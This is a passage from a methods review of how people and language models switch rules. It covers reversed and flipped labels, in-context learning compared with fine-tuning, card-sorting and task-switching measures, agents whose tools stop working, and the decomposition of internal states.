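The experimenter can also fine-tune a model on "Is it bigger than a shoebox?", save it, and then continue training with the same prompt but every label reversed. This resembles a person having to abandon a rule they have practised, and the saved versions let a researcher follow the change step by step.

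A model can learn the reversed labels while keeping the old rule, by working out the old answer and flipping it at the end. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found similar changes in small networks whose original abilities they knew. In one task, a network that could count one letter in a string had to learn to count another. In the training data, the second count always exceeded the first by a fixed amount, so the network could get the right answer by adding that amount to the old count. The researchers call such an added step a "wrapper". After fine-tuning, a linear probe could often still recover the original output, removing a few weights or neurons could restore the original behaviour, and a little more training on the old task brought it back quickly.

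A full reversal makes a wrapper especially easy to learn, because the same flip works for every word. Retraining the model on the original labels can help show whether it has kept the old rule. If it relearns them faster than a fresh copy learned them the first time, it has probably kept something from the first round, though some of the gain may come from practice with the format. The reversed rule also always comes second, after more training, so its effect is mixed with the effect of order. Training a second model on the two rules in the opposite order separates these effects.

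### The same task by examples and by fine-tuning

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested whether a model's internal states end up alike when it learns the same rule from examples in its prompt or through fine-tuning. The experiments mainly used Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, giving 10,000 possible inputs. If the pairs are plotted as points on a square, the rule is a straight line across it. Points on one side of the line are labeled "Baz" and points on the other side "Rud". Changing the angle of the line changes the rule and relabels some of the points. The researchers chose rare labels so that their meanings would not suggest an answer.

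For in-context learning, they put equal numbers of examples from each class in the prompt, up to 200 per class, followed by one new pair. For fine-tuning, they trained a fresh copy of the model for each number of examples, using the same examples in the same order. They tested every version on all 10,000 inputs.

Putting examples in the prompt and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy at similar speeds, but the fine-tuned model was more confident and made different mistakes. With few examples in the prompt, the model tended to give a pair the label of an earlier pair that shared one of its numbers. It also favoured a diagonal boundary, as if the label depended on which number was larger. Over 20 random sets of examples per angle, it overestimated a boundary of 30 degrees and underestimated one of 60 degrees, so both estimates shifted towards the 45-degree diagonal. Both methods did best at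 0, 45 and 90 degrees, but fine-tuning favoured the diagonal less.

The order of the examples could override the rule. When "Baz" and "Rud" strictly alternated in the prompt, the model gave the label that came next in the sequence, whatever the numbers were, even for pairs that the prompt had already labelled the other way. A pattern that repeated only every eight examples had little or no effect. Experiments that switch rules with labelled examples should therefore shuffle them and check that neither rule produces an alternating list.

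Confavreux and colleagues recorded the model's internal state at the last token for each of the 10,000 inputs, in all 32 layers. Within each layer, they compared every pair of states by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. With 200 examples per class, the early layers looked similar under both methods. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned model's states formed two groups pointing in opposite directions, one for each label. After in-context learning, the states in every layer still varied with the particular numbers. Number pairs that appeared as examples in the prompt also had noticeably similar states, whichever label they had.

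The grouping by label also appeared in Qwen3-8B, and it remained when the researchers froze the final weights that turn states into words. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, reduced the grouping, but the states still looked more like those from ordinary fine-tuning than those from in-context learning.

The study compared two ways of learning a rule, not the states of one item under two rules. Its evidence is also correlational, because the researchers did not alter the states to see whether the mistakes changed. Cosine similarity mostly reflects the largest differences between vectors, so the fine-tuned model's states might still contain a weaker signal about the numbers that a probe could find.

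The result nevertheless affects which method to use for the four words. If a probe can't find the usual answer "yes" for mouse in a model fine-tuned on the size rule, the fine-tuning may have suppressed it. The same model might still encode that answer if an instruction or examples switched the rule instead.

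## Measuring rule-following in people: card sorting and task switching

People can learn which rule applies from feedback, from a spoken instruction or from a cue on every trial, and psychologists have a standard test for each. Psychologists score card sorting by counting mistakes. Adults who see a cue on every trial make few mistakes, so task-switching experiments mostly measure how long they take to answer correctly.

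### Card sorting

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which David Grant and Esta Berg published in 1948, signals a change of rule only through feedback. Four cards lie in front of the person, showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles (*Personality, Psychopathology, Life Attitudes and Neuropsychological Performance among Ritual Users of Ayahuasca*). The person has to match each card from a deck of 64, which vary in colour, shape and number, to one of these four. The experimenter says only whether each match is correct.

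In an example from *Cognitive network reconstruction in individuals who use opioids*, a card with three red stars matches the red triangle by colour, the green stars by shape and the three crosses by number. After the participant makes ten correct matches in a row, the experimenter changes the rule without warning. A computer version of the test in *The Prominent Deck B Phenomenon in Schizophrenia* ends after six such runs or 128 cards, whichever comes first.

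A perseverative error is a match that follows the old rule after the rule has changed. Researchers count these errors separately from apparently random ones, as *Plasma Phospholipid Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Associations with Neurocognition* explains. Both kinds of error can produce about the same score. Suppose the deck has one card for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four numbers, and the rule changes from colour to shape. Colour and shape point to the same pile for 16 of the 64 cards, so someone who keeps sorting by colour gets 25% right, about the same as someone who chooses among the four piles at random. But the first person puts all of the other 48 cards in the pile that matches their colour, while the second puts only about 12 of them there.

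Some perseverative errors are unavoidable, because participants can't know the rule has changed until a match turns out to be wrong. Even then, two other rules remain, and a participant may try the wrong one first. A high error count could mean that the participant didn't notice the change, couldn't work out the new rule or couldn't stop using the old one.

The children's version, the Dimensional Change Card Sort, makes the first two explanations less likely because the experimenter states the new rule aloud. For example, a child sorts red rabbits and blue boats into two trays, one marked with a blue rabbit and the other with a red boat. After several cards sorted by colour, the experimenter announces that the game is now about shape. This is a full reversal, since every card now belongs in the other tray. Many three-year-olds keep sorting by colour.

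### Switch costs and congruency effects

In cued task switching, the rule can change from one trial to the next. *Contextual Features of the Cue Enter Episodic Bindings in Task Switching* describes an experiment similar to the one with "mouse" and "wardrobe". German speakers saw or heard the cue "Leben" (life) or "Format" (used here for size). Depending on the cue, they then judged a written noun as living or non-living, or as bigger or smaller.

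Psychologists take two main measures from such experiments. The switch cost is the average reaction time on trials where the rule has just changed minus the average on trials where it repeats. The congruency effect is the average reaction time for incongruent items minus the average for congruent ones.

A third comparison needs items that fit only one task. Suppose people judge either the letter or the digit in a pair of characters, using the same two keys for both tasks. The pair E9 fits both tasks, while E# fits only the letter task. In 1995, Rogers and Monsell found that people responded fastest to single-task items, more slowly to congruent two-task items and most slowly to incongruent ones, according to *On the Assimilation of Instructions*. The invented reaction times below, in milliseconds, follow that order.

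| Item | Same rule as last trial | Rule has just changed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits one task | 600 | 680 | 640 |
| Fits both, congruent | 630 | 750 | 690 |
| Fits both, incongruent | 670 | 830 | 750 |

For the two-task items, the average is 650 milliseconds when the rule stays the same and 790 when it changes, so the switch cost is 140 milliseconds. The congruency effect is 750 − 690 = 60 milliseconds. It is larger just after a rule change (80) than otherwise (40), as expected if the old rule interferes most right after it was used.

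Congruent items take 50 milliseconds longer than single-task items. Competition between keys can't explain this difference, because both rules assign the same key to a congruent item. The item apparently activates the other task as well. Some researchers instead average the times for congruent and incongruent items before subtracting the single-task time. This gives 80 milliseconds here but includes any delay from competition between keys.

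A missing congruency effect doesn't prove that someone has set the other rule aside. In *The Task Rule Congruency Effect in Task Switching Reflects Activated Long-Term Memory*, Meiran and Kessler found no effect on reaction times when the tasks lacked response categories that people already knew, such as "up" or "left". The effect appeared after people practised these tasks. Someone could therefore hold both rules in mind before the other rule is familiar enough to prompt a response.

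### What an item brings back

People who have judged an item under one rule can be slower to judge it under another, as Tobin and Race found with nouns. This is the most important finding from task switching for experiments that give the same items different labels, because the old rule can have a lasting effect on how people respond to particular items as well as on their general state.

In Waszak, Hommel and Allport (2003), *Task-switching and long-term priming*, people switched between naming pictures and reading words. Some stimuli appeared in only one task and others in both. Switch costs were larger for stimuli that appeared in both, even when more than 100 trials separated the two appearances. A general difficulty in changing tasks would have affected both sets of stimuli, so it can't explain the difference. Waszak and colleagues suggest that a stimulus becomes associated with the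 tasks in which it occurs, and can trigger the competing task when the current one is only weakly active, as it is just after a switch.

Henson and colleagues likewise say that people link an item to the task as well as to the response. Fixed answer keys make these two links hard to separate.

Dames, Kiesel and Pfeuffer (2022), in *Evidence for a Selective Influence of Short-Term Experiences*, separated them by reanalysing eight experiments with 453 participants in all. People judged either whether an everyday object would fit in a box of 37.5 × 30 × 13.5 centimetres or whether it contained a mechanism, such as a hinge or a wheel. A cue indicated both which judgement to make and which key to press for each answer. "K + G" meant left for small ("klein") and right for large ("groß"), and "G + K" meant the opposite. "M + N" and "N + M" did the same for mechanical and non-mechanical.

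Each object appeared twice, with the second appearance two to seven trials after the first. Suppose the first cue for a stapler is "K + G", so the correct response is "small" with the left key. The second cue can then change the classification, the key, both or neither:

| Second cue | Classification | Key | Change from first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| K + G | small | left | none |
| G + K | small | right | key |
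| M + N | mechanical | left | classification |
| N + M | mechanical | right | both |

People responded faster when the classification was the same as before, and also when the key was the same. Dames and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with and without an effect, and treated a factor above 3 as substantial. The factor was about 10⁵³ for the classification and 2 × 10⁸ for the key. Bayes factors don't measure the size of an effect, but the classification effect is also typically the larger one in experiments of this kind. It remained unclear whether the two effects influence each other, with a Bayes factor of only 1.6.

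A single earlier judgement produced both effects, and the analysis included only correct answers. A person can therefore answer correctly under the new rule while an earlier judgement still affects how fast they answer.

The experiments can't show whether people linked the stapler to the question about size or to the answer "small", because the answer for a stapler was always "small". Separating the two possibilities would require a question whose answer can change for the same object, such as whether the stapler is smaller than a box, asked with boxes of different sizes.

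Crossing nouns with rules makes carry-over a problem, because by the end of the session participants have seen every noun under both rules. The experimenter can present half of the nouns first under each rule, analyse first appearances separately and reserve some nouns for a single rule as a baseline. The nouns should also rotate between these groups from one participant to the next, as Horner and Henson's pictures did. These precautions are unnecessary for a language model with fixed weights if each trial has its own prompt.

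### Three explanations of the switch cost

One explanation for the switch cost is reconfiguration. To go from judging animals to judging size, a person has to attend to a different property and connect the keys to different answers, which takes effort. A second explanation is interference from the old task. The old rule stays active for a while, or the new rule is still suppressed because the person had to ignore it during the old task. A third explanation is retrieval. Seeing an item brings back an earlier encounter with it, including the task the person was doing then.

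The main evidence for reconfiguration is that people can prepare for a switch. The commentary *PEP Does Not Dispense with but Implements Task-Set Reconfiguration* (Monsell and McLaren, 2020) points out that the switch cost falls substantially when motivated people know the next task in advance and have time to prepare. To test this properly, the experimenter should give the cue earlier without lengthening the gap between one answer and the next item. Otherwise the old rule has more time to fade, and a lower switch cost would fit the interference explanation equally well.

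Switching tasks still impairs performance after a long preparation time, so the need to prepare can't fully explain the impairment. The rest could come from lingering interference or from retrieval, which a stimulus can't trigger until it appears. Waszak and colleagues' results favour retrieval as the explanation for at least part of it, because the extra impairment depended on the history of the particular stimulus.

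The explanations can also work together. Dames and colleagues found that an item's earlier classification had a larger effect when the previous trial required the same classification as the current one. Repeating the previous trial's key did not increase the effect. Recent activity and older memories of an item therefore seem to involve the same representation of a classification such as "small". Waszak and colleagues found instead that an item's history with the other task mattered more after a switch, but the two results may be compatible. Dames and colleagues' measure combines the help from an unchanged classification with the harm from a changed one, and the help may be what shrinks after a switch.

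According to Monsell and McLaren, most current accounts are hybrids in which control over the task competes with what is left of the old task. On this view, the switch cost measures how effective that control is, so the 140 milliseconds in the invented data would not be the duration of a mental switch. How fully people prepare also seems to depend on how likely the task is to change, so two groups could differ in switch cost only because one expected more switches.

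Monsell and McLaren were replying to Schmidt, Liefooghe and De Houwer, whose computer model of task switching works by retrieving past episodes. Schmidt and colleagues argued that the model made a separate reconfiguration process unnecessary. In the model, the cue activates a unit for the task, which then influences which response the item activates. Monsell and McLaren replied that activating the task unit is itself reconfiguration. This disagreement is mostly about words, but they also raised the empirical question of whether the model can reproduce both the benefit of preparation and the switch cost that remains after it.

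The same exchange concerns a flaw in the usual measure of switch cost. When the rule repeats, the cue often repeats too, and sometimes the item or the key does. Each of these can speed up a response. In an experiment by Schmidt and Liefooghe, these repetitions accounted for much of the apparent switch cost. Monsell and McLaren reply that many other experiments that prevented repeated cues or used large sets of items still found substantial costs. To prevent repeated cues, an experimenter can give each rule two cues, such as "animal" and "living", and never show the same cue twice in a row.

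### When people look up the answer

People sometimes memorise the answer to each combination of cue and item instead of applying a rule. Monsell and McLaren describe an experiment by Forrest and colleagues with only four items, in which some participants did this when the experimenters encouraged it and others did it on their own. These participants had almost no switch cost and gained nothing from extra preparation time, but they had large congruency effects that changed with practice. Participants given ordinary task instructions saw the same sequences of cues and items and showed the usual switch costs.

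A very small switch cost can therefore indicate lookup rather than skilful switching. Experimenters can tell the two apart by varying the preparation time as well as adding new items.

### Slowing that spreads to other tasks

*Beyond Feature Binding* (Meier and Rey-Mermet, 2012) reviews a slowing that neither reconfiguration nor interference between two particular tasks easily explains. In the basic experiment, people judged digits as odd or even, symbols as red or blue, and letters as upper or lower case, always in that order. In one block, a fifth of the letters appeared in red or blue, so they also fitted the colour task. People then slowed down on all three tasks, including the digit task, although nothing that black digits share with coloured letters would call up another task.

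The coloured letters might have had this effect only because they were rare. Rey-Mermet and Meier (2013), in *An orienting response is not enough*, tested this with 36 volunteers. Half occasionally saw red or blue letters, and the other half saw green or yellow ones, which were equally rare but didn't fit the colour task. Responses on later trials slowed by an average of 110 milliseconds after the red or blue letters and by 30 milliseconds after the green or yellow ones. Rarity therefore explains only part of the effect. Rey-Mermet and Meier propose that people link the conflict to the whole setting, so that continuing with any of the tasks brings it back. In support, they cite earlier work in which patients with amnesia slowed only briefly.

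A few items that fit both rules can therefore slow responses to the single-task items used as a baseline. An experiment should also present the single-task items in a block of their own, as these experiments did.

### Rules that people have heard but not used

A rule can produce a congruency effect before people have used it even once. *On the Assimilation of Instructions* tested this in four experiments. People read which key went with each of two words, but before applying that rule, they used the same keys to judge whether words were upright or italic. They responded 12 to 24 milliseconds faster when the correct key matched the rule than when it didn't. This is perhaps unexpected if costs come from retrieving past episodes, because people had no episodes of using the rule to retrieve.

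The experiments found no sign that people had also linked the words to the task. On average, people responded no more slowly to words with an instructed key than to words or letter strings without one. Earlier studies by Waszak, Brass and their colleagues had found the reverse. People responded more slowly to items that fitted an instructed but unused mapping, and there was no congruency effect. Those studies used eight mappings and frequent, unpredictable switches between colour and shape. *On the Assimilation of Instructions* suggests that eight mappings may be too many to keep ready, and that frequent switching gives people more reason to link each item to its task. Nobody has settled which of these differences matters.

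Instructions about a particular item can also affect later responses to it. In experiments by Pfeuffer and colleagues, people saw an item while a recorded voice gave its category and a key, such as "small, right", and did not respond themselves. They later responded more slowly if the item required a different category or a different key. Hearing the answer once can therefore be enough to give an item a usual answer, so an experimenter who explains the first rule using "mouse" as an example should leave "mouse" out of the test.

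## Measuring rule-following in language models

Before training a probe, a researcher should check that the model's answers follow the rule. Suppose a model answers "yes" for "mouse" under both the animal rule and the size rule, and a probe fails to find the active answer, "no", in the model's states under the size rule. The model may never have computed that answer, so the probe's failure reveals little. If the model does answer "no", the information must be in the network by the time it answers. A probe that misses it is probably reading the wrong layer or position, or is too simple.

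A successful probe can be informative even when the model's answers are wrong, as it was for the "Bob" prompts of Mallen and colleagues. But the researchers could tell that the internal state and the answer disagreed only because they had measured both.

### Scoring the answers

The basic report for an experiment with two rules gives the model's accuracy on congruent and incongruent items under each rule. These four numbers can also be used to estimate how often the model falls back on the old rule.

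Suppose a model under the size rule gets 5% of congruent words and 32% of incongruent words wrong. Let p be the share of trials on which it applies the animal rule instead, and e the rate of ordinary slips, which is assumed to be the same under both rules. On congruent words both rules give the same label, so the error rate is simply e. On incongruent words, the model is wrong if it applies the animal rule without a slip or the size rule with one:

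E = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, which gives p = (E − e) / (1 − 2e).

Here p = (0.32 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.30, so the model applies the animal rule on about 30% of trials. The estimate fails if congruent words are easier for some other reason. It can't be calculated for a full reversal, because there are no congruent items.

Researchers should also count the errors that match the usual answer, although this only adds information if there are at least three possible answers. With only "yes" and "no", every wrong answer to an incongruent word is the usual answer. With more options, a guessing model spreads its errors over the wrong answers, while a model stuck on the first rule keeps giving the usual one. Researchers should identify the usual answers by testing the model on each item under the first rule alone, since its answers may differ from the answer key.

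Researchers can score the answer a model writes or compare the probabilities it assigns to the permitted labels. A written answer may not match any permitted label, and excluding such answers can distort the score. Comparing probabilities always selects a label, even if the model would almost never write any of the permitted ones. Studies that score written answers should therefore report the share that match no label, and studies that compare probabilities should report the total probability of the permitted labels.

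Model rankings can also depend on how the prompt is worded and laid out, so a single prompt is a weak basis for comparing models. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six models five psychological tests, each with 30 variations in wording and layout. In 16% of the cases where either Qwen2-7B or Llama-3.1-8B led the other by at least ten percentage points under one variation, the other led by at least ten points under a different variation.

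### Flipped labels

In a flipped-label experiment, the researcher labels positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive" in the prompt's examples, then checks whether the model labels new reviews the same way. This fully reverses a rule that the model learned in pretraining from the ordinary meanings of these words.

Wei and colleagues tested language models on flipped labels in 2023. Models the size of GPT-3 eventually adopted the flipped labels and smaller ones did not, according to Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025). Krishna Kumar then tested eight openly available models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using up to eight examples, and concluded that models of this size cannot adopt flipped labels.

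The main evidence for that conclusion is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but any model would score zero, including one that followed the flipped examples perfectly. The rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, and no answer can match both because the two labels always differ.

Krishna Kumar's other figures, shown in the table below, are more useful. They show how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label in the five tasks with two labels. Where the model was given no examples, the figure is 100% minus its ordinary accuracy.

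| Task | No examples | Eight flipped examples | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 9.6% | 52.6% | +43.0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 7.6% | 51.6% | +44.0 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 30.8% | 55.3% | +24.5 |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 33.6% | 46.3% | +12.7 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 59.4% | 28.4% | −31.0 |

On film reviews, eight examples with flipped labels overturned the model's usual answer about half the time. A score near 50% could mean that the model was guessing, or that it flipped its answers for some sets of examples and not others, since each score averages over five random sets. Reporting each set's score separately would distinguish these explanations. On duplicate questions, the flipped examples made the model more accurate when measured against the true labels. Krishna Kumar suggests that when a model's usual answers are weak, even wrongly labelled examples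 can help it with the task.

Tasks with three labels give a clearer result. In MNLI, one such task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the flipped examples rotate the three labels. The Llama model gave the true label 58.9% of the time, the rotated label 27.0% and the remaining label about 14%, whereas guessing would have produced each about a third of the time. The 58.9% is close to the model's accuracy without examples, 60.9%, so it mostly kept to the labels' ordinary meanings.

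Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, reached the opposite conclusion with seven models of only about a billion parameters each. Three were transformers, two (Mamba and Mamba2) carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention, and two combine both designs. In each dataset, the researchers always replaced a given label with the same wrong one, and they gave the models up to 32 examples. They report that all seven models learned the flipped labels.

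Here "learned" means that a model scored higher than on the matching test without examples. By this standard, the Llama model in the table also learned the flipped labels in four of the five tasks. But a model with a strong usual answer starts close to zero on flipped labels, so it can improve a lot and still give the usual answer most of the time. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as success. No model could succeed by Krishna Kumar's measure, while Wang and colleagues counted any gain as success.

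Wang and colleagues also gave the models examples whose labels were all wrong. They counted the true labels as correct, and scores fell as the number of examples increased. With two labels, making every label wrong is the same as flipping them, so the same answers count as worse performance when the true labels are scored as correct and as learning when the flipped labels are.

The prompts also differed. Krishna Kumar's first told the model to classify a review's sentiment as positive or negative. The flipped examples contradicted that instruction, so a model that kept calling good reviews positive was following the instruction and ignoring the examples. Wang and colleagues describe a prompt without examples as containing only the query, so their models probably faced no such conflict. Seeing four times as many examples may also have helped their models follow the flipped labels. On film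 reviews, Krishna Kumar found that accuracy measured against the true labels fell 5 to 10 points with one flipped example and more than 40 with eight, and there was no sign that the effect had reached its limit.

In Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026), labels in the prompt seem to override meaning easily. Liu tested six base models (models not trained as chat assistants) with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models saw eight examples, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. They preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples were split evenly between the two labels.

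However, these examples don't demonstrate a flipped rule, because "always answer 'cat'" fits them perfectly. One model, Qwen3-8B, still chose "dog" 42% of the time when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and never when all eight were. Liu also tried examples labelled with a mixture of five short nonsense words. Four models then gave those words a combined probability of 42% to 67%, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. The models apparently treated the labels in the examples as the list of permitted answers, which a model can do without learning which label goes with which item.

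A flipped-label experiment can produce the same effect by accident, because if two labels are equally common, a random draw of four examples contains only one of them one time in eight. Experimenters should therefore put equal numbers of each label in the prompt. They should also use a chat model's normal message format. Liu found that chat models also favoured the repeated label when the prompt was plain text. The normal format reduced the gap to 18 points in one Llama model, although its effect varied between model families.

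The three studies are compatible if small models easily pick up the set of labels from a prompt, shift partway towards a flipped mapping, and seldom follow it fully after only eight examples. To test this, a researcher could give the same models between 0 and 32 balanced examples, with and without the conflicting instruction, and report how often the models give the flipped label as well as the gain.

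### Card sorting without reasoning

Flipped labels show the model the answers under the new rule. Card sorting is harder in one respect, because the model's only feedback is whether its last choice was right.

de Langis and colleagues turned the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test into text for six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The instructions warned that the rule would change and included an example of sorting by colour, shape and number. Each model then sorted 102 cards in one long conversation, with a new rule every 10 to 15 cards. It had to answer at once, without writing any reasoning first.

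The models chose correctly 27% to 44% of the time, while people in earlier studies scored 70% to 80%. The models did not improve as they saw more cards under the same rule, and their accuracy fell over the conversation. Larger models did no better overall.

Similar scores could hide different failures:

| Model | Correct | Follows the previous rule | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 43% | 31% | 26% |
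| Qwen2-7B | 44% | 50% | 6% |

Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-27B had similar accuracy but made different kinds of errors. When Qwen2-7B was wrong, it nearly always chose the card that fitted the previous rule, whereas Gemma2-27B made almost as many errors of other kinds.

### Card sorting with reasoning

*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) tested three commercial models on a card-matching task with 64 cards. The rule changed after ten correct matches in a row. The researchers presented the cards as images or as text, and asked for either an immediate answer or step-by-step reasoning first. They ran each combination ten times per model and also tested 30 people. The table shows the average number of rules completed.

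| Participant | Immediate answer, images | Immediate answer, text | Reasoning first, images | Reasoning first, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

People completed 4.7 rules on average. All three models came close to that or exceeded it when they reasoned about cards described in text, but they almost always failed when they answered immediately. The two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other largely because de Langis and colleagues allowed no reasoning.

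The researchers regard written reasoning as an unfair advantage because their human comparison came from tests in which people answer in about a second. But people typically need about two cards to work out a new rule, and they may think silently about the feedback while doing so. A model that must answer immediately can do this only in its internal states. Neither immediate answers nor written reasoning matches the human test exactly, so anyone claiming "human-level" performance should specify which condition they mean.

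The models might have done well because their training data included descriptions of this famous test. To check, Hao and colleagues rewrote it as a task about classifying alien planetary systems by orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The results were similar, so the models did not depend on the familiar cards. However, the structure of the test was unchanged, so the models could still have recognised it.

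This experiment also shows why counting perseverative errors, in which a participant keeps using the old rule, can mislead. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged only 1.7 perseverative errors and 40 others when it answered immediately about images, but 6.8 perseverative errors and 3.5 others when it reasoned about text. It made more perseverative errors when it did well because a participant can only persist with a rule after finding it. Reports therefore need to give the number of rules completed alongside the count.

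### Card sorting with later models

These models date from 2024, so their scores don't show how current models perform. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) tested ten models, most of them newer, that all reasoned before choosing a card. The rule changed after five correct matches in a row. Each completed rule scored 5 divided by the number of cards needed, and each unfinished rule scored zero. A participant who makes only one error after a change needs six cards and scores 5/6, or 0.83, so scores around 0.8 are close to the best possible.

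With three possible rules and cards described in text, eight of the ten models scored between 0.76 and 0.85, with GPT-5 the highest. The other two, GLM-4.6V and Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 0.30 and 0.23. Across all versions of the test, 11 people averaged 0.78 from memory and 0.84 when they could see their earlier choices and the feedback. The 0.84 average is the fairer comparison because the models always had that history in the prompt.

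The models' scores differed much more when the cards were shown as images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 still scored at least 0.80, but Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 0.84 with text to 0.11 with images. The rules were the same in both versions, so Grok probably had trouble reading the cards rather than changing rules. Experiments with pictures should separately test whether the model can name each card's colour, shape and number.

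Adding a fourth possible rule, background colour, affected some models even in text. GLM-4.5V fell from 0.77 to 0.31. When feedback had already ruled out at least one rule, it still sorted by a ruled-out rule on 68% of turns. Haznitrama and colleagues also added notes listing the features matched on recent turns and whether each choice was correct. The notes tended to help with images, but even in the harder version the improvement was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

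These studies make it hard to tell how much newer models have improved at changing rules, because the tests differ in number of cards, run length and scoring. Only the experiment by Hao and colleagues varied reasoning while keeping the model and cards the same. A later release date doesn't guarantee success, since Qwen3-VL-235B did poorly in 2026 even with reasoning, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched people on the older version of the test.

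### When a tool stops working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, replaced the cards with software tools. The study tested agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a calendar search. Each agent arranged meetings over 90 turns, using three groups of five search tools. The tools had different names but did the same job, and only one group worked at a time. The requests remained similar when the working group changed, so the agent had to discover the change from failed calls.

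The working group changed without notice after turn 15. After turns 40 and 65, Ye split each run into three copies and made a different group work in each. One copy kept the same working group as a control. The table shows what happened when a group that had never worked became the only working one after turn 40. Each model had 16 runs, except Claude Opus 4.8, which had six.

| Model | Search calls to the working group | Turns completed successfully |
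|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 17% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 23% | 39% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the largest share of its calls to the group of tools that worked, yet it completed fewer turns than Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Those two models often called several groups in the same turn, including the one that worked, which wasted calls but usually completed the turn. Card sorting doesn't allow this, because a card can go on only one pile. An experiment with agents therefore needs to report both whether they found the working tool and whether they stopped using the others.

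In the control copies, where nothing changed after turn 40, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 86% of its calls to the working group, so the change caused its drop to 40%. MiMo-V2.5 made only 40% of its calls to the working group even in the control, so its low share after the change partly reflects a failure to settle on any group. A low total score in card sorting could likewise combine trouble settling on a rule with trouble adapting when the rule changes.

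Ye then instructed the models to reuse the tool that had just worked, switch groups immediately after a failure and avoid mixing groups. To score a whole run, Ye multiplied together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each potential change, so two shares of 50% give 0.25. With these instructions, GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. The averages for MiMo-V2.5 (0.13 to 0.15) and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (0.25 to 0.32) rose much less.

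GPT-5.5 could evidently detect the changes and act on them, so its low score without the instruction came from how it uses tools by default. In a small follow-up with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores hardly changed when failed calls returned a clearer message saying that the tool was temporarily unavailable. The two models that benefited from the instruction also ranked higher on a general index of capability, but four models are too few to show that capability was the reason.

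### Written reasoning and internal states

Reasoning improves card sorting but complicates the study of internal states. Before choosing a card, a model may write that the rule is probably colour. The word "colour" is then part of the text the model processes when it chooses, so a probe that reads the rule from its state at that point may only be detecting that word.

To find out whether the internal state carries the rule, a researcher can record the state before the reasoning begins or require an immediate answer. If the researcher requires immediate answers, behaviour has to be measured again, because a model that changes rules correctly after reasoning may fail without it. If it fails, the researcher can state the rule in the prompt so that the model doesn't have to infer it from feedback. The experiment then tests whether the model can apply a rule, and no longer whether it can discover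 that the rule has changed.

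## Separating item, rule and their combination in internal states

A system that answers correctly under both rules may represent "mouse" and the size rule separately, or something specific to that pairing, such as the answer "no". When every item appears under every rule, simple averaging can distinguish these possibilities.

### Item effect, rule effect and interaction

Let h(r, x) be the internal state for item x under rule r. It is the sum of four parts:

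h(r, x) = m + I(x) + R(r) + C(r, x)

- m, the grand mean, is the average state over all items and rules.
- I(x), the item effect, is the average state for item x over the rules, minus m.
- R(r), the rule effect, is the average state under rule r over the items, minus m.
- C(r, x), the interaction, is what remains of h(r, x) after subtracting the other three parts.

Suppose one unit (a single number in a network's activation vector, or the signal from one electrode) gives these readings:

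| | Item A | Item B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule one | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Rule two | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The grand mean is 5. Item A averages 6 and item B averages 4, so the item effects are +1 and −1. The rule effects are also +1 and −1. For item A under rule one, these parts add up to 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, but the reading is 8, so the interaction is +1. It is also +1 for item B under rule two, and −1 in the other two cells.

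The readings differ from the grand mean by 3, −1, −1 and −1, and the squares of these differences add up to 12. The item effect is +1 or −1 in each of the four cells, so its squares add up to 4. The same is true of the rule effect and the interaction, so each of the three accounts for a third of the variation.

With two items and two rules, a unit that responds differently only to item A under rule one still has two-thirds of its variation attributed to separate item and rule effects. Finding those effects therefore doesn't exclude units that respond to particular pairings.

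For a whole vector, the researcher does the same calculation for every unit and adds up the squares. Brain recordings contain noise, which can look like an interaction. With 60 words and two rules, the item effect and the interaction each have 59 free values, while the rule effect has only one, so noise inflates the rule effect least. To guard against mistaking noise for an effect, a researcher can estimate the parts from half of the trials and check that they reappear in the other half.

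### Where the active answer lies

The same calculation works on the correct answers themselves, with "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1:

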